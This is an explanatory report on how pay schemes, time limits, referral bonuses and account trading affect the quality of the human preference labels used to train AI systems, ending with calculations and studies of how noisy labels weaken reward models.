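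Piece rates can work well when employers can trace bad work. Mao and colleagues cite a study of Safelite Glass, whose fitters replace car windscreens. Productivity rose 44% after the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates, under a policy that discouraged careless fitting.

### Time spent and accuracy

The evidence that hurrying makes judgements less accurate is mixed. In the proofreading experiment, each extra minute went with another 0.42 mistakes found. But in *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) found hardly any connection between time and accuracy when Mechanical Turk workers ticked off the activities they saw in short videos. The correlation between a worker's time and recall was 0.227, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in recall. The correlation with precision was 0.036.

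Speed did not predict agreement in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, where Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9. The biggest gain in speed came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell sharply only after the pace had levelled off. By then, two of the three students had begun to give the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet, but their speed would not have revealed this. Agreement is also not the same as accuracy, because three tired people can agree on a wrong label.

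In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether content came from a human or an AI, and whether it was true. Judgements that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about the source 56.4% of the time and about the truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 47.8% and 67.3% for quicker ones. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges chose which of two texts seemed human. Overall, they chose texts written under one of the study's two conditions 54% of the time, but the fastest quarter of judgements, made in under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the conditions. In three-quarters of all cases, the judge hadn't opened either text in full.

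Other researchers found no reason to distrust their fast raters. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories and scored them on six qualities. The typical comparison took 5.2 minutes, but one rater's median was 1.8 minutes. The researchers kept this rater's scores because the pace was steady and removing the scores changed the results no more than removing those of some of the slowest raters. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers assessed AI outputs, and the reported advantage was similar across subsets split by time taken.

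The story comparison is weak evidence that fast raters are as good as slower ones. Each story was about 450 words long, so reading both in 108 seconds would mean reading 500 words a minute, about twice the usual adult speed, with no time left for scoring. A steady pace doesn't show that the rater read carefully, since someone who skims every story also keeps a steady pace. The researchers had no right answers to check the scores against, so they could show only that the fast rater had not distorted the results.

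People also decide quickly when a choice is easy. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites experiments in which faster decisions tended to mean clearer preferences, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strongly a rater prefers one option. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s and which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies to preference labels. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. In the simplest version:

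P(choosing the better response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here v is how much better one response is than the other, and a is how much evidence the rater wants before choosing. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av. In the formula with tanh, tanh(av) rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows.

If a is 1 and v is 0.5, the rater picks the better response 73% of the time. A hurried rater who settles for half as much evidence decides in about a quarter of the time but is right only 62% of the time. A careful rater, with a still at 1, is just as quick when the pair is obvious enough that v is about 4.1, and is then right more than 99.9% of the time. Response time alone therefore doesn't show whether a rater hurried through a close pair or carefully judged an obvious one. Comparing raters on the same pairs removes some of this ambiguity,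 though people still differ in taste and reading speed.

### From short tasks to long comparisons

Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long AI answers to a deliberately difficult question, about 12 times as long as the hourly workers spent on each planet graph. They presumably spent most of that time reading, which the simple drift-diffusion model leaves out. Workers paid per graph spent about 13 seconds less on each graph than hourly workers did, but a rater who reads only the opening paragraphs of two long answers might save several minutes. The temptation to rush could therefore be greater in AI work, and rushing could do more damage.

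The proofreading results may apply better to comparisons of AI responses, at least when the responses contain factual errors. Ho and colleagues' tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, and both proofreading and careful comparison require reading several hundred words closely for faults that are easy to miss. But the researchers knew where the faults were. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns that the studies in which pay improved quality all used work that someone could check against objective criteria. A vendor can't pay raters a bonus for choosing the right response if it doesn't know which one is right.

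A piece rate encourages speed even when a task has no right answer to check against, because a rater who finishes sooner can start the next task sooner. The finding that piece rates make people faster is therefore more likely to hold for AI raters than the finding that bonuses make them more accurate. The resulting loss of accuracy is harder to carry over, since it depends on the responses and on how fast the rater was already working. The planet hunters also worked for an hour at most, usually much less, for around $5 an hour, so a rater who expects months of better-paid work from a vendor has more to lose by being careless.

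Researchers can no longer repeat these experiments on the same workforce, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). They would have to recruit people elsewhere, or persuade a vendor to randomly assign its own raters to different pay schemes and let outsiders see the labels.

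## Pay and time limits in AI rating work

Most of the evidence about people who rate today's AI systems comes from job advertisements, interviews, a union survey and lawsuits. These sources describe the pay rules and time limits that raters work under, and sometimes how raters responded. They almost never include the labels, so they can't show whether the labels got worse. (Scale AI's internal records of spam in its work for Google are a rare exception.)

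### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Pay varies widely with a rater's qualifications and country. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Scale AI's platform Outlier offers up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to an essay by Julián Posada that Rest of World published in November 2026 and Infobae summarised.

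Mercor says average pay on its platform is $111 an hour. According to Dagens PS, Mercor puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31, based on figures from job sites, with simple tasks paying $12 to $25. Mercor is recruiting, so it has a reason to make its own pay look good by comparison.

Surveys of raters suggest lower earnings. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors and earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. They included content moderators and search-result raters as well as chatbot raters, so the $15 median may understate what chatbot raters earn.

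The hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A rater who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another 8 hours without pay averages $11.76 an hour.

In Europe, the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works studied 35 people who worked for Outlier. The workers earned an average of €1,214 a month, but some made more than €4,000 and others barely €100, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. Many relied on the platform for at least 70% of their income. Outlier says on its website that it has more than 900,000 registered experts and has paid them more than $600 million in total. That is an average of about $670 each since the platform began, so most people who sign up probably earn very little.

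Raters who depend on this work for their income may become more careful or more hurried, depending on whether the vendor is quicker to punish mistakes or slowness.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

The best-known case concerns people who rate Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Google doesn't publish the number of contractors who do such work, but a union organiser estimated for The Nation (2025) that there may be as many as 12,000 across seven to ten companies. GlobalLogic employs about 1,400 raters under its contract with Google, and those hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues, The Nation found. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

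The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour. One rater had 30 minutes for each task at first and 15 later. Another described 10-minute tasks.

Halving a task's time limit can more than halve the time left to check the responses. Suppose a rater compares two responses of 500 words each. Reading them takes about 4 minutes at an ordinary pace, whatever the limit. A 30-minute limit leaves 26 minutes to check facts and decide, a 15-minute limit leaves 11, and a 10-minute limit leaves 6.

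Press reports in 2023 described even shorter tasks for people who rated Google's AI at vendors such as Appen and Accenture. Some tasks had a limit of three minutes, and others had a limit of 60 seconds. Google's raters in 2025 may not have had more time for the same amount of work, because their tasks may have involved much more reading.

Some of the pressure came from competition for Google's business. A rater at Digitive, one of the staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic, recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the company had not yet secured the project. This is one person's memory, but it fits the incentives of a vendor that has to win a contract on cost or speed. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that the Dutch nonprofit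 SOMO, which traced the data suppliers of five large technology companies, concluded that clients can affect working conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines.

Another Digitive rater said the time estimate was "the almighty driver", especially after layoffs. Raters knew that everyone was under the same pressure, but not whether they were average or ahead of the others, and some worked themselves to exhaustion.

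GlobalLogic's raters also had accuracy targets. One in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy, although there was almost no training and the written guidance didn't cover the range of responses that raters saw every day. A target like that could discourage hurried work if the checks were reliable. But while raters can always see how long they are taking, those who don't know how the company measures accuracy can't tell how much a few extra minutes would help.

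Many people who describe these conditions are campaigning to change them. Levario, who led tasks on a team of GlobalLogic raters, circulated a union survey about pay and benefits in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces" and was accused in a complaint of illegally silencing workers. Raters who speak publicly therefore tend to be the most dissatisfied or the most willing to take risks. Others may have similar experiences and keep quiet, so public accounts don't reliably show how common the problems are.

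### What Google's ratings are for

Google told The Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. If so, hurried work at GlobalLogic would not affect a model the way preference labels do, through a reward model.

The reply fits some descriptions of the job. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google searches for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows raters the results side by side. Raters judge which version better meets the user's needs. Google can use these judgments to choose a version without training anything on them.

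Poor ratings could still mislead Google about which version to choose. Suppose careful raters would prefer a new version of a model 55% of the time. If three in ten judgements are made at random, the new version wins only 53.5% of the time, and Google needs about twice as many ratings to be equally sure that it is better. If hurried raters instead favour whichever version gives longer answers, collecting more ratings won't help, and Google may release the worse one.

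*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also describes data workers who provide feedback for preference training, but as part of a general account of the industry. It doesn't establish that anyone trained Google's Gemini models on GlobalLogic's ratings. Google's statement doesn't rule out indirect effects, and outsiders have no records that would show how large those effects are.

### The rule against skipping

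Google used to expect raters who lacked the "critical expertise" for a specialised response to pass it to someone who knew more about the subject. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google changed this policy in late 2024 and told raters to judge the parts they understood instead of skipping such prompts.

The change might have prevented raters from skipping every task that looked hard. It may also have been sensible for judgements of style, since a person without medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is clear. But that person might not notice a wrong dose. Checking the dose takes time, so a short limit gives the rater a reason to judge the answer on its clarity alone.

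In the union survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Only 13% said this never happened. The survey covered many vendors and clients, so these figures don't measure the effect of Google's rule.

### When a task runs over

In the same survey, 69% of respondents had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks. More than half of them thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. If everyone answered the question, that is somewhat more than 55 people. The union tested the survey on its own members, then spread it through social media and workers' networks, and people with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

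Even a time limit set at the true average, like Handshake's, is too short for many tasks. How much this degrades the data depends on what the vendor does when a rater exceeds the limit.

Some vendors stop paying once a task passes a time limit. A Telus rater who checked YouTube videos for violations of the site's rules said that the paid time was five minutes, even though a video could be three hours long, and that this made it hard to be accurate. Other Telus raters reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, someone who spent ten minutes on a video would earn $7 an hour. The task was content moderation rather than comparing AI responses, but the pay rule is the same as the five-minute cap per comparison in the earlier example.

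A former Outlier rater described a harsher rule on some projects, where a task that ran past its maximum time expired and the rater received nothing for it. Suppose the maximum is one hour, the rate is $20 an hour and a careful judgement needs 70 minutes. Under Handshake's rule, the rater would be paid for the first hour but not the last ten minutes, earning $20, or about $17 an hour. If the task expires, the rater earns nothing. Even a very conscientious rater with five minutes left therefore has good reason to submit an unfinished judgement.

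The same rater had also worked on adversarial probing, which means trying to make a model fail. Raters had two hours to do this and were paid only if the model failed in that time. As the deadline approached, a rater would have a strong reason to report a doubtful failure as a real one, which could make the model look worse in the data than it was. The rater talked about the pressure but did not say they had done this.

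Raters also respond to short time limits by skipping tasks or passing them to someone else instead of submitting bad labels. More than 60% of those surveyed did this at least occasionally because they did not have enough time, and 33% did so frequently every week. The final label may be better if a more expert rater with more time takes over, but if everyone skips the same long task, it may get no label, or only one from the rater least worried about getting it wrong.

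### Accounts from 2026

More recent accounts suggest that time limits can tighten during a project. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria worked through a vendor for a leading AI developer. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues lost the pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled.

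Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week. In her last two weeks she billed three hours in total, because other people claimed new tasks within seconds. The same amount of work split among three times as many people would have given each nearly 7 hours a week, so either there was less work or her colleagues were faster at claiming it. One Mechanical Turk worker had blamed this kind of competition for rushing. Her colleagues also worried openly that they might lose their place over a single poor rating, which would have been a reason to take care. It is unclear from the account whether the fear of missing tasks or the fear of a poor rating affected the work more.

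Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers for his feature in The Verge in March 2026. According to Posada's essay, nearly all of them described growing demands, less time for each task and falling pay. Victoria's project was therefore probably not a freak case, although a journalist's interviewees are not a random sample. One of them, a designer who labelled videos for Meta, described the same pay cut as the workers on Mercor's Musen project, so that account is probably not a separate case.

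Posada has spent six years interviewing platform workers, most of them in Venezuela, and argues that experts now face conditions that Scale AI first imposed on lower-paid workers. The clause that lets Outlier close an account without notice appeared word for word in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, Scale AI's older platform. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier can also withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides that a rater broke the rules.

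Dagens PS mentions a worker who reported losing $3,000 in unpaid earnings after being accused of cheating, which the worker denied. That is far more than the penalty of about $95 needed to make careful work worthwhile in the earlier audit example. But a penalty encourages care only if careless workers are more likely to receive it than careful ones. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former Outlier rater was locked out for three months for unspecified violations until a manager intervened, and concluded that an automatic system had flagged them without a real reason.

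Raters also complained that they couldn't learn from rejections. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for keeping their jobs were completely clear. One former Outlier rater wanted to appeal against a reviewer who knew less about the subject, but managers said it was "a numbers game" and advised doing more good tasks to raise the average. This would raise the rater's score but leave the disputed judgement uncorrected.

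### Lawsuits over pay and hours

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former rater, sued Scale AI, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives in San Francisco. He alleged that Scale AI docked raters' pay when tasks took longer than the company had estimated, and that it moved people to lower-paid projects without notice, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases.

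The defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million but deny breaking the law and say the raters were independent contractors. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Up to about $4.2 million will go to lawyers. A judge gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026, but had not ruled by November 17, Infobae reports. Because the case settled, no court will decide whether Scale AI docked pay as McKinney described.

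The other suit, White v. Mercor, began in a federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. The plaintiff accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors, as Koo reported in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026). The plaintiff also alleges that Mercor set their rates, controlled their hours, watched their screens with the program Insightful and deducted hours before paying them. Mercor's own pay rules allow such deductions, so the practice may not be in dispute. The effect of these deductions on data quality depends on what the person checking the screenshots counts as idleness. If long stretches without typing count, a rater who spends 20 minutes reading a legal memo could lose pay for taking the care that the developer wants.

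In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, as Morse reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026). On November 12, the court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but the text of the ruling was not public as of November 16. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are among Mercor's clients, are not parties to the case.

Both suits depend on whether raters are employees. California law presumes that they are unless the company proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, so a vendor that had to treat its raters as employees would find it harder to leave the last ten minutes of a task unpaid.

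A company that employs its raters could still set quotas or drop the slowest ones. In the union survey, 81% of respondents were employees. Even if every contractor in the survey had worked to time estimates, about six in ten employees must have done so too.

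## Referral bonuses and hurried recruitment

A referral bonus, paid to someone who brings in a new rater, affects who does the rating, while a piece rate or time limit affects how carefully they do it. Someone with no legal training, for example, may misjudge a legal memo even with an hour to read it and no reason to hurry.

Vendors screen applicants, but a referral bonus can still raise the share of unqualified raters by changing who applies. Suppose a screening test passes 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. If 200 people apply and half are qualified, the vendor gets 90 qualified raters and 10 unqualified ones. If a bonus then leads people to post links widely on social media, and another 800 people apply, of whom only 80 are qualified, the same test passes 72 more qualified raters and 72 more unqualified ones. The unqualified share rises from 10% to about a third.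 A vendor that urgently needs people may accept this. A bonus could instead improve the pool if raters recommended only their most capable colleagues.

### What vendors pay for

Mercor pays a referrer 20% of the recruit's earnings until the total reaches four times the recruit's hourly rate, which takes 20 hours of work. Kim's *Mercor*, a profile for an investment firm, reports that pay on the platform averaged $85 an hour in October 2025. At that rate, a referral is worth up to $340. The referrer gets nothing for people Mercor doesn't hire or for hours in a paid work trial. Once the recruit is hired and any trial is over, the referrer earns from the first billable hour, and the payment doesn't depend on a separate test of the recruit's work. Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions* required the recruit to complete the project, but the company's newer guide omits this condition.

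Anyone can refer people to Mercor, even without having worked for it. Referrers may post jobs publicly, and even buy advertising slots on LinkedIn, as long as they don't pose as Mercor. The company advises them to choose experts they have worked with, and limits each referrer to 100 new people in 30 days to encourage "quality over volume". That limit is loose, since few people could vouch for 100 experts a month. If Mercor hired them all at $85 an hour, the referrer could make $34,000. A recruit who doesn't recognise the referrer can dispute the link, and the referrer has five business days to prove they had been in contact.

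Outlier typically pays a referral bonus once the recruit reaches a milestone, such as a number of finished tasks or an earnings threshold. It shows the current amounts only to account holders. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Outlier encourages raters to refer people they can "personally vouch for". But if rejected tasks count as finished, a bonus for finished tasks rewards the referrer equally for a careful recruit and a careless one. Outlier's guide for referrers doesn't specify whether they count.

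Handshake AI and Alignerr also publish their referral terms, as does micro1 in *Refer your network to help build the future of AI*. The data company Appen recruits raters through its platform CrowdGen, whose *Refer your friends and earn $20 per referral* gives the terms for a project that evaluates social media videos.

| Vendor | Bonus | When the referrer earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 20% of the recruit's earnings, up to 4 times the hourly rate | From the first billable hour |
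| Handshake AI | 10% of the recruit's hourly rate, for up to 40 hours | After 10 hours of approved and paid work |
| micro1 | A fixed sum of up to $3,000 | After 10 approved hours |
| Alignerr | Two payments, which vary by country | After onboarding, then after 10 hours of labelling |
| Outlier | Visible only to account holders | After milestones such as a number of tasks |
| CrowdGen | $20 | After 750 evaluations within two weeks that meet its quality metrics |

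Mercor and Handshake both pay referral bonuses of up to four times the recruit's hourly rate, but Handshake spreads the bonus over twice as many hours. If a recruit on $50 an hour loses the job after 8 hours, a Mercor referrer earns $80 and a Handshake referrer earns nothing. Handshake also doesn't count work that it later reverses toward the bonus. Its referrers therefore have more reason to pick someone who will last.

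CrowdGen's bonus is the only one in the table with an explicit quality condition, but it also has a deadline. To meet it, the recruit has to complete about 54 evaluations a day, at 40 cents each, so the referrer needs to find someone who is fast as well as accurate.

### When the bonus is paid

Imagine a referrer with an evening to spare, who can either persuade one well-qualified former colleague to apply or post a link that attracts ten strangers. The colleague has a 90% chance of finishing onboarding, an 80% chance of working ten hours and a 70% chance of doing so and passing a quality check. For each stranger, the chances are 50%, 15% and 3%. With a bonus of $50, the referrer can expect to earn:

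| The vendor pays when a recruit | One colleague | Ten strangers |
|---|---|---|
| finishes onboarding | $45 | $250 |
| works ten hours | $40 | $75 |
| works ten hours and passes a quality check | $35 | $15 |

The colleague is the better choice for the referrer only if the bonus depends on quality. A bonus for ten hours' work would depend on quality indirectly if the vendor removed poor raters quickly. If fewer than 8% of the strangers lasted ten hours, the referrer would earn less from them than from the colleague. At a vendor that accepts nearly everything, a recruit can reach ten hours just by continuing to work.

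A quality condition doesn't stop people from posting links, because $15 is good pay for a post that may take only a minute. The vendor would also have to limit the number of referrals or deduct something for recruits who fail. CrowdGen sets no limit for its video project, but its *Egyptian Arabic project referral* capped referrals at six people.

Some people might refer themselves. At Mercor, a rater who opened a second account through their own referral link would earn 20% extra for the first 20 hours. Mercor forbids this, checks referrers' identities and bans both accounts if it catches someone.

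Recruiting too many people can also make existing raters hurry. Outlier tells raters that referring someone doesn't affect their own access to projects, but that can't be true of a project with limited tasks. A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that tasks on Outlier had become very scarce as the number of workers grew. Some people stayed up all night to catch new tasks.

### Referrals at ordinary employers

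In other industries, workers hired through referrals often do at least as well as other workers. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, studied personnel data from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high tech. Referred workers had similar skills to other workers and were about as productive on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents.

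However, in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) found that larger bonuses brought in more recruits but worse ones. Their 13-month trial covered 238 stores in a European grocery chain and introduced referral schemes at random. In some stores, the bonus was as much as 40% of a month's take-home pay, paid only if the referrer and the recruit both stayed for at least five months. In a 2019 draft, they report that attrition was 40% lower among referred workers than among similar colleagues, but that this advantage shrank as the bonus grew.

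They explain the decline by supposing that workers care about their friends and recommend only those who would suit the job, but that a larger bonus lowers this standard. As an invented example of a similar idea, suppose a worker would pay $100 to avoid the embarrassment of recommending a friend who fails. It then makes sense to recommend only friends whose chance of failing is below 20% if the bonus is $20, or below 80% if it is $80.

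The findings may not carry over to anonymous remote work, mainly because someone who posts a link for strangers won't be embarrassed by a bad referral, so even a small bonus makes it worth recommending anybody. The grocery workers also had to wait five months for their money, whereas some vendors pay after ten hours. And people who stay longer aren't necessarily better raters, since someone who has found a way to earn $40 an hour by hurrying has good reason to stay.

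The doubt is weaker for specialists. A lawyer who recommends a former colleague has a professional reputation to protect, and Mercor's bonus, at four hours' pay, is much smaller than the grocery chain's largest one. There is also some encouraging evidence from an online labour market. In three field experiments published in 2016, Amanda Pallais and Emily Glassberg Sands found that referred workers did better than their visible characteristics predicted. This was particularly true when they worked directly with the person who had referred them, but raters usually judge responses alone.

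None of this research measured the quality of AI training labels, and there seems to be no study of how referral bonuses affect it. A vendor could find out by varying the bonus at random, as the grocery chain did, and comparing the recruits' accuracy.

### Rater accounts for sale

A vendor that chooses its raters well may still not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms, including CrowdGen. Outlier's pay depends on the country, so someone in Kenya can gain by buying an account registered in Europe or North America, or by working on one and splitting the pay with its owner. One seller advertised an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Half of that would still be more than twice Outlier's top rate for Tagalog work in the Philippines.

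The workers use residential proxies, which make their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. A man with a Kenyan number asked a reporter posing as a Spanish resident for ID and a phone number to open an Outlier account. He said he got ten false accounts ready for work each day. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so the experiment didn't show whether the account would have passed that check.

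The size of the trade is hard to judge, because some of the traders are swindlers. The seller with the $35 account asked for $70, took $100, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. But when the reporters advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, six Kenyans talked to them. One said that an account owner in Canada gave him 50%. Another sent images of work he had done on an Italian account.

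Some of these people may be good raters. The man with the Canadian account said he had experience in maths and chemistry, and that poor work was what got accounts suspended. A capable mathematician can check a proof as well from Nairobi as from Milan. But the data is worse if the developer wanted an Italian speaker to judge Italian prose, or if the vendor assigned a task because of a degree that only the account's owner has. The vendor's accuracy records also become unreliable if several people share an account.

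The trade in accounts also weakens the threat of removal. If a replacement account really cost $70 and paid $35 an hour, a rater could earn back its price in two hours, losing only that and any time spent waiting for the account. A man who said he managed a team of Kenyan raters told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he was looking for more.

Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid raters to share, buy or sell accounts, or to disguise their location. The company told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting work and that it investigates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier had noticed the company banning many more people. AlgorithmWatch doesn't link the trade in accounts to referral bonuses, and the gap in pay between countries is enough to explain it.

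### The Bulba Experts project

Hurried recruitment may have done more damage at Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project to train Google's AI. Scale AI was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields, but according to internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained in 2025, contributors inundated it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the story and quotes the documents' description of the spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

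Former workers blamed Scale AI's recruiting. "They just hired everybody who could breathe," one told Inc. A former manager at Remotasks, who reviewed contributors' work, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and that there weren't enough people to track them down. According to former contractors, many spammers still got paid, and some who lost their accounts came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

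A missing degree could explain incorrect information, but not gibberish. People who submit gibberish are exploiting the pay rule, whatever their qualifications, so the project seems to have suffered from both poor selection and a lack of effort. Landymore doesn't mention referral bonuses or describe how Scale AI paid the contributors, so we can't tell from this case what part the bonuses or the pay method played.

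Part of Scale AI's response was to select people by country. In memos and guidelines, it instructed staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This would have shut out qualified people in those countries, but not a Kenyan using a Canadian account.

Scale AI disputes the story. Its spokesperson Joe Osborne, whose statement appears in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before delivery to customers. Such safeguards could plausibly catch gibberish, which any reviewer can recognise, but a confident wrong answer to a specialist question is harder to catch, especially if the reviewer isn't a specialist either. The published accounts are good evidence that bad work reached the vendor, but they don't give the share of Bulba's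 work that was spam or the amount that reached Google. Landymore wonders whether the bad work also contributed to errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, but offers no evidence that it did.

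## How careless labels weaken a reward model

A rater who picks one of two poems without reading either adds random error to the data, because such choices don't favour any kind of response. A few of these labels do little harm, but a large number make the reward model score good and bad responses closer together than careful raters would, and may also make it rank some responses in the wrong order.

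Researchers usually study the effect of careless labels by reversing some of the labels in a dataset at random and training a model on the result. These experiments show how bad labels affect a model, but not how many bad labels raters produce under a piece rate or a time limit.

### The effort-share model

Liu and colleagues describe a rater's care with a single number, the effort share η. The rater judges a fraction η of the tasks carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If careful raters prefer response A with probability p, the labels will favour A with probability:

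observed preference = ηp + (1 − η) / 2

Suppose careful raters prefer A 90% of the time and η is 0.7. Careful judgements in favour of A make up 63% of the labels, and coin flips that favour A add another 15%, so 78% of the labels favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so the gap falls from ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs, with the same η.

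| Careful raters who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Gap with careful labels | Gap with actual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

A still scores higher than B in every row, as it would for any η above zero. But the gap shrinks most where careful raters agree most. Even if they were unanimous, the gap could not exceed 1.73. A response with a dangerous mistake, which 99% of careful raters would reject, scores only slightly worse than one that 90% would reject.

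A smaller gap makes preference training favor the better response less strongly if the developer keeps β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the same. Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. Training would ideally make A 81 times as likely as B with a gap of 2.20, but only about 13 times as likely with a gap of 1.27. If the model wrote only these two responses, the smaller gap would make it write B, the worse one, 7.4% of the time instead of 1.2%.

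The developer could make up for this by lowering β to about 0.29, but that value would be too low for the 60% pair and too high for the 99% pair. Lowering β would also amplify every other mistake in the reward model.

Small gaps between scores can also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower limit on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. Halving every gap divides the variance by four, which raises the limit by about 60%. Developers commonly rescale rewards before training, but this can't completely undo the damage because carelessness shrinks some gaps more than others.

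### Training on reversed labels

A coin flip gives the wrong answer half the time, so an effort share of η has the same effect as reversing (1 − η) / 2 of a careful rater's labels. An η of 0.7 corresponds to reversing 15% of them, 0.6 to 20%, and 0.2 to 40%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made an early measurement of the effect of wrong labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in a conversation. A much larger reward model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They measured the win rate, or how often the larger model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

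When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were random. Errors that fell mainly on close pairs did about as much damage as errors spread evenly over all pairs.

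If carelessness were the only source of errors, a vendor's raters would have to be very careless to reach the steep part of this curve, since the error rate reaches 40% only when η falls to 0.2. But real datasets also contain other errors. Gao and colleagues cite research in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were counted as wrong. If a quarter of labels would be wrong even with careful raters, the total reaches 40% when η falls to 0.4.

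Newer models show a similar decline under ordinary training. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations and asked GPT-5 to judge the results. The win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO fell from 85.4% with no labels reversed to 80.4% with 20% reversed and 69.8% with 40% reversed. Some of the dataset's labels were already wrong before any were reversed.

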